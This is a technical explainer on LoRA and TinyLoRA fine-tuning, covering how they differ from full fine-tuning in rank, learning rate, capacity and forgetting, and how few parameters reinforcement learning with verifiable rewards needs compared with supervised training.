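$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^\top G$$

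With $B = 0$, the gradient for $A$ is zero, so the first step changes only $B$. From the second step on, both matrices change. If both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither would ever change.

To see what this does to the update, hold $A$ at its starting value $A_0$ and use plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$. After several steps,

$$\Delta W = -\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 \Big(\sum_t G_t\Big) A_0^\top A_0$$

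Full fine-tuning would add up the gradients without the last factor, $A_0^\top A_0$. Multiplying by this factor keeps only the part of each gradient that lies along the 16 input directions in $A_0$. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a LoRA adapter as a gradient compressor.

In practice, training also changes $A$, but this may not matter much. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) analyses a single LoRA layer in the limit of large width and large rank. With the standard initialization, the contribution of changes to $A$ shrinks towards zero as the rank grows, so $A$ behaves like a fixed random projection and nearly all the learning happens in $B$. In that limit, LoRA would itself be a kind of random-subspace training, with a flat set of reachable updates.

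Real adapters don't quite reach the limit. Hu and colleagues compared the trained $A$ matrices of a rank-8 and a rank-64 adapter for GPT-3 and found that their strongest input directions were largely the same. Random matrices show no such overlap, so training must have moved $A$ enough to produce it.

### What α and r do

The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-1 pieces, one for each column of $B$ and the matching row of $A$. On the first step, every piece has the same expected change, so without a correction a rank-64 adapter would initially move four times as far as a rank-16 one. Dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average and removes this difference. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines, September 2025) reports early learning curves so similar across ranks that the researchers suspected a bug.

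The constant $\alpha$ scales the whole update. Most fine-tuning uses the Adam optimiser, which adjusts each parameter by a step of roughly constant size whatever the size of its gradient. Under Adam, raising $\alpha$ is much like raising the learning rate, and Hu and colleagues set $\alpha$ once and didn't tune it. But $\alpha$ and the learning rate are not fully interchangeable. Thinking Machines considered $\alpha$, the scale of $A$'s random start and separate learning rates for $A$ and $B$, and showed that only two combinations of these four settings matter: one that determines the size of the first updates, and one that determines how many steps pass before $A$ has moved substantially from its start.

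Advice on $\alpha$ varies. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) set $\alpha = 2r$, which cancels the division by $r$. At rank 256, they found that an $\alpha$ of 512 did much better than 256 or 32 at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines kept $\alpha$ at 32 for every rank and could not improve on that value. The choice matters when comparing ranks, because a badly chosen scale in a high-rank adapter can make the extra rank look useless.

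### Merging and cost

After training, a developer can compute $W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ once and store the result as an ordinary weight matrix. The merged model has the same size and speed as the base model. Subtracting $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ recovers $W_0$. Alternatively, a server can keep one copy of the base model and many separate adapters. For GPT-3, with rank-4 adapters on two matrices per layer, Hu and colleagues reduced the stored file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

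LoRA also saves memory during training, since Adam keeps two running averages for every number it trains. For GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The saving in computation is smaller. For a matrix with $N$ rows and columns, Thinking Machines count $3N^2$ multiplications per token in full fine-tuning and $2N^2 + 6Nr$ in LoRA, which skips the gradient for $W_0$. At $N = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. Training isn't always faster, though. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA tended to run slower than full fine-tuning with standard software and a fixed batch size.

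### From low dimension to low rank

Hu and colleagues were inspired by the experiments of Li and colleagues and of Aghajanyan and colleagues. They suggested that because fine-tuning has a low intrinsic dimension, the change to the weights also has a low "intrinsic rank". They called this a hypothesis, and it does not follow from the earlier result.

An update restricted to a random subspace normally has full rank, even when it is just a single number times a fixed random matrix. The intrinsic-dimension experiments therefore showed that a few hundred directions contain a good high-rank solution, but they did not test whether a good low-rank solution exists.

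A low-rank update can still have many trainable parameters. Training along 322 random directions was enough for RoBERTa-Large to reach 90% of its full fine-tuning score on MRPC. Hu and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters with about 800,000 parameters for the same model and task, roughly 2,500 times as many. The comparison exaggerates how many parameters the task needs, because they were aiming for the full score and did not look for the smallest adapter that would work.

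*RandLoRA* (2025) is designed to produce a full-rank update with few trained parameters. It adds up many fixed random low-rank matrices and trains only their scaling coefficients. For a 4,096 by 4,096 update built from rank-16 matrices, its formula gives 1,052,672 trained parameters and a rank of 4,096. LoRA with about the same number of parameters reaches rank 128.

A task that places few constraints on the weights may have both a low intrinsic dimension and a low-rank solution. Jang, Lee and Ryu proved a version of this in 2024. According to the review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), they showed that full fine-tuning on $N$ training examples has a solution of rank at most about $\sqrt{N}$, provided that the model's outputs respond almost linearly to the change in weights. For MRPC, which has 3,700 examples, that limit is about 61. The proof shows that such a solution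 exists, but full fine-tuning may well reach a different one.

### What LoRA's success confirms

The main evidence for low rank in the 2021 paper is that raising the rank $r$ hardly helped. With adapters on two of the attention matrices in each layer, GPT-3 turned questions into database queries with 73.4% accuracy at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. Adapting more matrices helped more than raising the rank. With adapters on only one of the two, accuracy was 68.8% at rank 1 and 70.0% at rank 64.

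This is good evidence that rank 1 was enough for that model and task, but weak evidence about the update that full fine-tuning would make. Every update that Hu and colleagues decomposed came from LoRA training, which cannot produce an update with rank above $r$. They also doubted that a small rank would always be enough, and wrote that retraining the whole model could certainly outperform LoRA with a small rank if the task were in a different language from the pretraining text.

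Later work sometimes draws the stronger conclusion anyway. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), a rank-4 adapter with 0.26% as many parameters as the image model matched a rank-64 one, and neither differed detectably from full fine-tuning. The paper calls this "an empirical confirmation of the low intrinsic rank hypothesis", but matching scores show only that a good low-rank update exists. The match is also imprecise. Over three runs of the larger model, full fine-tuning was ahead by 0.018 on a score of about 0.7, with an uncertainty of 0.060, so a gap of several hundredths could have gone undetected.

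Full fine-tuning usually produces updates of high or even full rank, as *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) found in published models. This is compatible with LoRA because, as Biderman and colleagues explain, it shows only that training does not typically find low-rank solutions and leaves open whether they exist. LoRA's success shows that they do exist for many tasks and that gradient descent can find them when the update is restricted to low rank.

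### Where LoRA fell behind

Early comparisons were favourable to LoRA but used fairly easy tasks. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, RoBERTa-Large averaged 89.0 with LoRA and 88.9 with full fine-tuning. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on harder material in code and mathematics. They used both continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text and instruction tuning on question-and-answer data, with about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. They tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning. The table gives the best scores for LoRA at rank 256, the highest rank they tried.

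| Training data | Test | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | Writing short programs | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Raw mathematical text | Grade-school problems | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Code instructions | Writing short programs | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics instructions | Grade-school problems | 63.4% | 64.2% |

In continued pretraining, LoRA needed all 20 billion tokens of code to roughly match what full fine-tuning achieved with 4 billion, and the gap widened with more data. In instruction tuning, LoRA caught up with full fine-tuning, but on code it did so only at high rank. After four passes through the code instructions, rank 16 reached 35.8% and rank 64 41.7%. On a broad mixture of instructions, lower ranks also matched full fine-tuning.

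LoRA also did less damage to other abilities. On three tests of common sense and science knowledge, the models trained on code instructions averaged 0.509 with rank-64 LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. The difference was small for models trained on mathematics.

Researchers still dispute how much of this protection comes from low rank. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) points out that Biderman and colleagues compared forgetting only at the learning rate that was best for learning. A lower learning rate makes full fine-tuning learn less but also forget less. When the paper varied the learning rate in GPT-2 experiments, some full fine-tuning checkpoints learned more and forgot less than LoRA. But Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, though not at every learning rate.

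### Dataset size against adapter capacity

Thinking Machines tested when LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning. They trained Llama and Qwen models with ranks from 1 to 512, tuned the learning rate for every condition, and measured the loss directly instead of scoring generated answers. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves on a dataset of instructions and one of worked reasoning. Lower-rank LoRA followed the same curve at first but then learned more slowly, and this slowdown began earlier at lower ranks.

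They explain this in terms of capacity. Earlier research estimated that language models can store about 2 bits per parameter, which is at the low end of the range Tan and colleagues later measured for adapters. Judging by typical loss values, a dataset contains at most about 1 bit of information per token. If the adapter can store more information than the dataset contains, LoRA should keep up with full fine-tuning.

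The arithmetic only partly fits the experiments of Biderman and colleagues. A rank-256 adapter on every matrix of Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters, which can store roughly 1.3 billion bits. Twenty billion tokens of raw code could contain up to 15 times that much information, so it makes sense that LoRA fell behind. The code instruction data contains at most about 73 million bits, slightly less than the 80 million a rank-16 adapter can store. But a rank-64 adapter, which can store 320 million bits, still did clearly worse than a rank-256 one. Something other than storage must have held it back, perhaps slower learning or poorly chosen settings.

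Estimates of capacity are rough. The figure of 1 bit per token is what memorising the data would take, and learning a general skill from it should take less. Reinforcement learning needs so little capacity that rank 1 was enough. In a test of supervised training on clinical notes by the AI company Baseten (2025), ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples, as expected, while rank 8 and above still matched full fine-tuning.

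### Which layers get an adapter

A language model's layers contain attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and MLP matrices, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, and many later users copied them. Thinking Machines found that this works clearly worse than adapting the MLP matrices, even with a similar number of trained parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank-256 attention adapters with 0.25 billion parameters did worse than rank-128 MLP adapters with 0.24 billion. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no further benefit. Biderman and colleagues had earlier found that most of the gain came from the MLP matrices.

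One possible reason is that layers with more weights generally contribute more to how a training step on one example changes the model's predictions on others. An adapter that leaves out these layers therefore can't reproduce the early steps of full fine-tuning, however high its rank.

### The learning rate and the batch size

LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines fitted a formula to runs on 14 models and found that LoRA's best rate was 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning, though they had no theory to explain the number. For runs of under about 100 steps, the factor seemed to be closer to 15, because $B$ starts at zero and the adapter learns slowly at first.

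Chen, Villar and Hayou have since shown that the tenfold rule is specific to the standard way of setting up the adapter's two matrices and doesn't follow from low rank alone. If $B$ starts random and $A$ starts at zero, with a constant multiplier of 1 in front of the product, their theory predicts that LoRA's best learning rate scales with the width of the model in the same way as full fine-tuning's and does not depend on the rank. In their tests, the best rates for the two methods did coincide.

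LoRA also handles large batches poorly. The batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each update. On 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew. Raising the rank did not help, which suggests that the cause is training a product of two matrices instead of a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so developers can often avoid this problem. According to *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026), the best batch size depends on the amount of data but hardly on the rank or model size, so developers can search for it on a small model.

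Poor tuning has probably distorted much of the literature. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 30% of 64 papers on LoRA and its variants had tuned the learning rate. When they tuned plain LoRA and nine variants proposed as improvements, all ten ended within 1 to 2% of each other. He and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants.

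### Replications in 2026

The largest supervised comparison so far mostly supports Thinking Machines, but it found LoRA very slightly worse than full fine-tuning rather than equal to it. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained nine models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four datasets from business customers, with 5,000 examples each. Full fine-tuning had a loss equal to or lower than LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the base model. At the recommended settings, the difference in loss shrank from 0.008 nats per token in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest. A difference of 0.003 nats means that full fine-tuning gives the correct token a probability about 0.3% higher in relative terms.

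Even that small advantage may not mean better answers. O'Neill and colleagues checked that lower loss goes with higher judged quality among runs of the same method on the same model and data. They did not establish that this holds when comparing the two methods.

They found that extra rank stopped helping at about 64, whereas Biderman and colleagues had recommended 256 for code. But they trained on 5,000 examples rather than 100,000, which requires less capacity. They also put the ratio of best learning rates at about 33 instead of 10. Each learning rate they tried was roughly three times the previous one, so the two ratios differ by only one step of their grid. Their runs were also short, at about 80 to 625 training steps, and Thinking Machines had expected a higher ratio for short runs.

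*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which trained a model to recognise unsafe prompts, reports a less favourable result for LoRA. Over 15 runs per method, full fine-tuning averaged 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%, a difference too large to be chance. The paper fixed the learning rates in advance at the usual ratio of ten to one, and both turned out to be four times too high. This lowered the validation score by 0.2 percentage points for full fine-tuning and 3.4 for LoRA, more than the whole gap between the methods. LoRA can therefore match full fine-tuning, but guessing the learning rate is riskier with LoRA.

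### Where LoRA training can settle

Even if a good low-rank update exists, training might not find it. The loss depends on the product $BA$, and this can create points where gradient descent stalls. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are single numbers and the loss is $(ab - 1)^2$, the loss is a parabola in the product $ab$. But as a function of $a$ and $b$, it has zero slope in both directions at $a = b = 0$, where the loss is 1 and not its minimum of 0. A small disturbance is enough to leave that point. Larger matrices might also create poor local minima, where every small change increases the loss although a much better solution exists elsewhere.

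Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, proved that such traps must look different from a good solution. They assume that the best possible update $X_\star$ for full fine-tuning has a rank $r_\star$ no higher than LoRA's rank $r$. They also assume that the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl around $X_\star$, at least for updates of rank $r$ or less within a certain distance of it. Let $c > 0$ be the lowest curvature of this bowl and $C$ the highest.

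If $2c > C$, the bowl is so regular that there are no traps, and wherever training settles within that distance is a global minimum, meaning that no other update has a lower training loss. Real models are rarely that regular. In the usual case, training ends either at a global minimum or at a trap with two visible features. The trap lies far from $X_\star$, and it uses all of the available rank, because its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ satisfy

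$$\sigma_r \;\geq\; \frac{2c}{C}\,\sigma_{r_\star}$$

Kim and colleagues call this "failing loudly." They estimated the curvatures for RoBERTa-Base on a sentiment task and found that $C$ was about eight times $c$ at rank 8. The best update had rank 3. The eighth singular value would therefore be at least a quarter of the third in a trap, but close to zero in a good solution. An engineer could check this after training by computing the update's singular values.

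Training is unlikely to end in a trap because it begins at $\Delta W = 0$, and fine-tuning solutions tend to be close to the base model, while traps are far from it. Kim and colleagues produced a trap by starting from large random values in both matrices. That run ended with a large, high-rank update and poor test accuracy. Smaller random starting values worked normally.

Weight decay, which penalises the size of the trained numbers, also helps. Penalising the squared entries of $A$ and $B$ has the same effect as penalising the sum of the singular values of their product, which pushes weak singular values to zero. The theorem's first assumption depends heavily on this penalty. When Kim and colleagues ran full fine-tuning on the sentiment task without it, the highest rank among the updates was 749, close to the maximum of 768. As they increased the penalty, the highest rank fell to 107, 5,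 3 and 1. With little or no weight decay, it is less clear that a low-rank best update exists, although they extend the theorem to best updates that are only approximately low-rank.

The warning also becomes harder to detect as the rank increases. At rank 32, $C$ was about 320 times $c$, so the weakest singular value in a trap need only be 0.6% of $\sigma_{r_\star}$, which would be easy to miss. At rank 64, the estimate of $c$ was negative and the theorem no longer applied. The estimates come from 1,000 random samples, which can easily miss the flattest directions, so the true values of $c$ may be even lower. A global minimum here minimizes the loss on the training data, so reaching it does not determine how the model will behave on prompts unlike those it trained on.

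## How few parameters reinforcement learning and supervised training need

Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about 2.5 million parameters in a model with 7.6 billion weights, because each adapted matrix needs a column and a row whose lengths depend on the model's width, not the rank. Morris and colleagues used TinyLoRA, a variant of LoRA that can train any number of parameters down to one, to compare RLVR and SFT with far fewer parameters than LoRA's minimum.

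### From LoRA to one shared number

TinyLoRA builds on LoRA-XS, which Bałazy and colleagues introduced in 2024. LoRA has to learn which input directions matter and which output directions to change. LoRA-XS takes both from the base matrix $W$. It computes the SVD of $W$, keeps the $r$ strongest singular directions, freezes them, and trains only a small matrix $R$ that connects them:

$$W' = W + U\,\Sigma\,R\,V^\top$$

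For an input $x$, $V^\top$ measures how far $x$ lies along each of the $r$ strongest input directions. $R$ mixes those $r$ numbers, $\Sigma$ scales the results by the singular values, and $U$ turns them into an output. Only the $r^2$ entries of $R$ are trainable, however wide the model is. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 2, $R$ has four trainable entries, while LoRA at the same rank trains 16,384 parameters.

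LoRA-XS still needs at least one trainable parameter for each matrix it adapts. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 such matrices, seven in each of its 28 layers, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 560.

TinyLoRA removes this limit in two steps. The first is to build $R$ as a weighted sum of $u$ random matrices:

$$W' = W + U\,\Sigma\,(v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u)\,V^\top$$

Each $P_i$ is a fixed random $r \times r$ matrix, and training adjusts only the $u$ weights $v_i$. This is the random-subspace method applied to the small matrix $R$.

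The second step is to let several matrices share the same $v$. Each matrix keeps its own singular directions, so the same number has a different effect in each. If the 196 matrices in Qwen2.5-7B are split into groups of up to 16 and each group shares one number, there are 13 numbers to train. If all 196 share one number, training can only scale a fixed random change to the whole model up or down.

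| Method | Numbers trained in Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7,615,487,488 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | about 2.5 million |
| LoRA-XS, rank 1 | 196 |
| TinyLoRA, one number per 16 matrices | 13 |
| TinyLoRA, one number for all matrices | 1 |

Morris and colleagues chose the remaining settings by experimenting on models with 3 billion weights. Keeping two singular directions per matrix worked slightly better than keeping one, but keeping more made the results worse. They suspect that extra frozen directions make $v$ harder to train. Giving each matrix a single number of its own also worked better than having matrices share several.

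TinyLoRA can change a matrix only along its two strongest singular directions. *The Path Not Taken* found that unrestricted RLVR mostly avoids the strongest directions. A TinyLoRA run that scores well has therefore probably found a different solution than full fine-tuning would.

### Thirteen parameters on grade-school mathematics

The main experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with 7,500 for training. The reinforcement learning algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same problem and compares them with each other. Answer $j$ with reward $R_j$ gets the advantage

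$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If one of four answers is right, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all four are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Morris and colleagues sampled four answers per problem and went through the problems three times. They tried seven learning rates at each adapter size and averaged over three random seeds. These are the accuracies they report for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

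| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues estimate that to reach the same score, it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than those reinforcement learning needs.

They also trained on 8,523 harder competition problems and tested on six sets of mathematics problems. Before this training, the model averaged 40.3% across the six sets. Training 13 parameters raised the average to 50.1%, training 196 raised it to 53.2%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%. Training 196 parameters therefore achieved 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 13 achieved 66%.

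Smaller models needed more trained parameters. In the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, training 16 parameters achieved only 29% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 252 achieved 80%. Across the Qwen2.5 family, larger models came within 5% of their full fine-tuning score with fewer trained parameters in absolute terms. Morris and colleagues suggest that models with trillions of weights might need only a handful for many tasks, but this extrapolates far beyond the sizes they tested.

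Llama models typically needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K.

### Where the model started

The 15-point gain from training 13 parameters depends on a starting score that may be wrong. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's GSM8K score as 76% in the text but 88.2% in their table of results on the six tests, where 76.0% is the score of the 3-billion-weight model. In the same table, the model scores 91.8% after training with 13 parameters, a gain of 3.6 points.

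If the correct starting score is 88.2%, an SFT score of 83% is a loss of 5 points instead of a gain of 7. The advantage of reinforcement learning over SFT at equal size does not depend on the starting score. It is 8 points with 13 parameters and 11 points with 120.

The reported starting accuracy of the 3-billion-weight model is also inconsistent. In an experiment on file sizes, Morris and colleagues describe reaching 70% on GSM8K as an improvement of more than 10 points, which implies a starting accuracy below 60%, but their table lists it as 76.0%.

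Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) ran TinyLoRA on ten models, which is the most useful outside check. They mainly wanted to know whether Bayesian optimisation could replace gradient training for such small adapters, but they ran GRPO throughout for comparison. They scored models both by sampling, where the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and by greedy decoding, where it always picks the most probable token. Before adapter training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 90.9% on GSM8K with sampling and 91.7% with greedy decoding.

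They also used the same six tests as Morris and colleagues. With greedy decoding, the untrained model averages 51.4% on them, higher than the 50.1% that Morris and colleagues report after training 13 parameters. The two groups did not use identical prompts, graders and length limits, so these figures are not directly comparable. But the evaluation setup evidently changes the score by about as much as training the 13 parameters did. Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully fine-tuned scores in their table from an earlier paper, so part of the gain in the table could come from a change in evaluation.

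When Kulkarni and colleagues trained up to four parameters of this model with GRPO, its sampled accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems, changed by at most 1.2 points. Rank-32 LoRA raised accuracy on MATH-500 by only 2.9 points. Alibaba had already trained the model with reinforcement learning for mathematics, which left little room for an adapter of any size to improve it.

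### What a right-or-wrong reward can teach

Morris and colleagues explain the gap between RLVR and SFT by the amount of information each has to absorb. Thinking Machines had already made the reinforcement learning half of this argument precise. For a sampled answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the gradient that changes the weights is

$$g = A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The second factor depends only on the model and the text it wrote. Only the advantage $A$ depends on the checker. So the gradient can't reveal more about what the checker accepts than the advantage does:

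$$I(g\,;\,\text{reward rule} \mid \text{training so far}) \;\leq\; H(A)$$

Here $I$ is the information that one quantity gives about another, and $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record an outcome. A right-or-wrong reward has an entropy of 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 when it always fails. The limit applies to algorithms that use a single score at the end of each answer. Thinking Machines point out that other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as training a model to predict its surroundings, could extract much more information.

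"LoRA Without Regret" tested whether a low-rank adapter has enough capacity for reinforcement learning, using Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen was avoided because its pretraining data included material that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. Training used about 10,000 competition problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits if each answer provides at most one bit. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information. Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning on these problems and on GSM8K, to within the noise of reinforcement learning. LoRA also worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning.

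In a larger experiment on harder problems, with the base version of Qwen3-8B, training also progressed almost identically at every LoRA rank and with full fine-tuning. The LoRA models and the fully fine-tuned ones all began to write longer reasoning, check their own work and backtrack. Thinking Machines predict that LoRA could also reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone on about 5.3 million sampled answers.

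TinyLoRA is a harder case for the argument. Morris and colleagues' GSM8K runs produced 90,000 rewards (7,500 × 4 × 3), which carry at most 90,000 bits. Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits, less than a four-hundredth of that. Their real capacity may be even lower. At the rate Tan and colleagues measured in much larger adapters, 13 parameters would hold 26 to 44 bits. A 208-bit description is also short enough to prove a limit on how far average performance can drop on new problems.

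The one-bit limit explains why rank-1 LoRA is enough, but not why 13 parameters are. It caps how much a model can learn from the rewards, and the task may require learning far less. The model may learn the same few things from thousands of rewards, for example that the checker accepts an answer only in a certain form.

The upper limit is higher for SFT. At about 1 bit per token, 7,500 worked solutions of 100 tokens each would contain up to 750,000 bits, roughly eight times the figure for reinforcement learning. But SFT needed 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters, so the difference in bits explains only part of the difference in parameters.

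Morris and colleagues also argue that SFT has to absorb useless detail along with the useful, and this half of their argument may matter more. In reinforcement learning, an irrelevant habit, such as a favourite turn of phrase, appears in both right and wrong answers. Its effects on the weights tend to cancel out over many samples, while the effects of what distinguishes right answers from wrong ones accumulate. SFT has no wrong answers to compare with, so the model learns the habit too.

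The experiment by Morris and colleagues does not isolate this effect. In their theoretical argument, they assume for simplicity that the SFT examples are correct answers the model could have written itself. But their SFT runs trained on given answers, which the model might never have written. They acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs could behave differently. Running SFT on the model's own correct answers would help show how much of the gap comes from the reward and how much from the unfamiliar text.

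Supervised training can also succeed with very few parameters when its targets are short. RoBERTa-Large needed only 207 parameters to pass the 90% threshold on MRPC, where each label is a single yes or no. The difference that Morris and colleagues found may therefore be due largely to whether a model learns from one bit per answer or from a whole page of text, rather than to the training algorithm.

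### Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek

Kulkarni and colleagues simplified TinyLoRA by having all weight matrices share one $v$ at every size, and drew separate random matrices $P_i$ for each weight matrix. They set the learning rate by a rule rather than by search. Their results are therefore not an exact replication, and they do not claim to match the best settings of Morris and colleagues. But they used eight random seeds for each setting with four or fewer parameters and covered four model families.

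Training adapters of up to four parameters with GRPO barely changed accuracy in three of the four models. The changes were at most 1.9 points on GSM8K or MATH-500 for these three, the 7- and 8-billion-weight base models of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. The table shows greedy accuracy on GSM8K, with changes in percentage points.

| Base model | Untrained | Change with 4 parameters | Change with rank-32 LoRA |
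|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | +1.4 | +18.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4% | +0.2 | +19.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2.7% | −0.3 | about +2 |

One possible cause is a shortage of rewards. The 7- and 8-billion-weight models were trained on hard competition problems, and early in training Llama answered only 3% correctly, Mistral 2% and DeepSeek 1%. In 90 to 97% of the groups of four answers, all four got the same reward, so the group had no effect on the weights. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 42% correctly, and all four rewards were the same in 43% of its groups.

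Scarce rewards cannot be the whole explanation for Llama and Mistral, because training with LoRA had the same problem and still gained about 19 points. Bayesian optimisation, which can use answers even when the whole group gets the same reward, also found little improvement for the tiny adapters. GRPO can reach better weights with LoRA, but these apparently lie outside the few random directions that TinyLoRA can adjust. DeepSeek 7B hardly improved even with LoRA, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of adapter size.

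This resembles the sharp threshold in the intrinsic-dimension experiments. Llama's threshold on these problems seems to be higher than Qwen's, since Morris and colleagues did get Llama to 85% with about 500 parameters. Qwen also needs more than a few parameters when the model is small. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained four parameters, the base model's sampled GSM8K accuracy rose by 6.9 points at 7 billion weights but by 2.1 at 1.5 billion, although they gave the smaller model easier training problems.

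The choice of directions can matter more than their number even in Qwen. With the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, TinyLoRA reaches 87.2% accuracy on GSM8K by training 8,064 parameters, and training 129,024 does not improve it. In *BoostLoRA*, Anantha, Levato and Price (2026) instead trained 12 parameters at a time. After each round they merged the adapter into the weights, collected the training problems the model still got wrong, and trained a new adapter on those problems along the next two singular directions of each matrix. The model reached 89.1% after up to 20 rounds, or at most 240 trained parameters in total.

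The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the new method. Anantha and colleagues took the TinyLoRA scores from Morris and colleagues instead of running both methods, and their own procedure trains for many more rounds. They also choose what to train on next based on the model's failures, which adds information not included in the count of 240 numbers.

Their work extends the result beyond mathematics. Trained on 374 programming problems with a reward for code that ran correctly, the same model improved from 49.8% to 57.2% on new problems from the same collection. On a separate programming test, its score rose from 72.6% to about 79%, while full fine-tuning on the 374 problems lowered it to 57.9%. Because this is also a Qwen model, these results do not help explain the difference between model families.

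### What a tiny update changes

Thirteen trained parameters take up 26 bytes, which is too little to hold the rules of arithmetic, let alone the methods of competition mathematics. Most of what the trained model uses to solve a problem must therefore already be in the base model. This doesn't explain why the base model used it less reliably before training.

For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, much of the answer lies in how the model picks its tokens. Kulkarni and colleagues measured its accuracy on MATH-500 before and after GRPO:

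| Trained parameters | Sampled answers | Greedy answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 64.0% |
| 4 | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| 256 | 60.4% | 67.1% |

Tiny adapters raise the sampled score by up to 17 points, but they raise the greedy score, for which the model always picks the most probable token, by only about 3. Even with 256 trained parameters, the sampled score remains below the untrained model's greedy score. A small update could produce most of the sampled gain by shifting probability toward the tokens the model already favors, so that it less often samples an improbable token that spoils the solution. The pattern is stronger on GSM8K, where training 256 parameters raised sampled accuracy from 64.9% to 80.5% while greedy accuracy stayed at about 88%.

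Rank-32 LoRA, with 81 million parameters, raised the sampled score on MATH-500 to 72.0%, 8 points above the untrained model's greedy score. So with a large enough adapter, reinforcement learning did more than make this model sample the answers it already preferred more often. The version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised in mathematics is also an exception at small sizes, since training four parameters raised its greedy accuracy on GSM8K from 68.8% to 76.7%.

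However, a gain in greedy accuracy need not mean better reasoning. The 1.5-billion-weight mathematics version of Qwen often ended its greedy GSM8K answers by repeating the same text over and over. Kulkarni and colleagues found that a single TinyLoRA direction could stop this repetition. Two parameters chosen by Bayesian optimisation raised greedy accuracy from 41.5% to 68.8%, partly by stopping the repetition.

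Morris and colleagues suspect that tiny updates change the style of the answers, particularly their length. Longer reasoning often improves results in mathematics, and a model may need very few parameters to learn to write more. In their runs on competition problems, models with more adapter parameters tended to write longer answers and earn more reward. That fits the idea but doesn't show that the extra length raised the reward, because a model that reasons better might also write more. Forcing the untrained model to write equally long answers would be a more direct test.

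Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar idea earlier, in *Tina*. They hypothesise that LoRA quickly adapts a model to the format of reasoning that earns rewards, while leaving its knowledge mostly intact. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model with LoRA and reinforcement learning, and their best version cost about $9 to train and evaluate. It solved 43.3% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, up from 23.3% before this training. The examination has only 30 problems, so the gain is six more correct answers, and the starting model had already learned to reason from the outputs of a much larger one.

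Gan and Isola's experiments with random changes to the weights support the format explanation more directly. More than half, but not all, of the gain on GSM8K came from correcting the format of answers that were already right.

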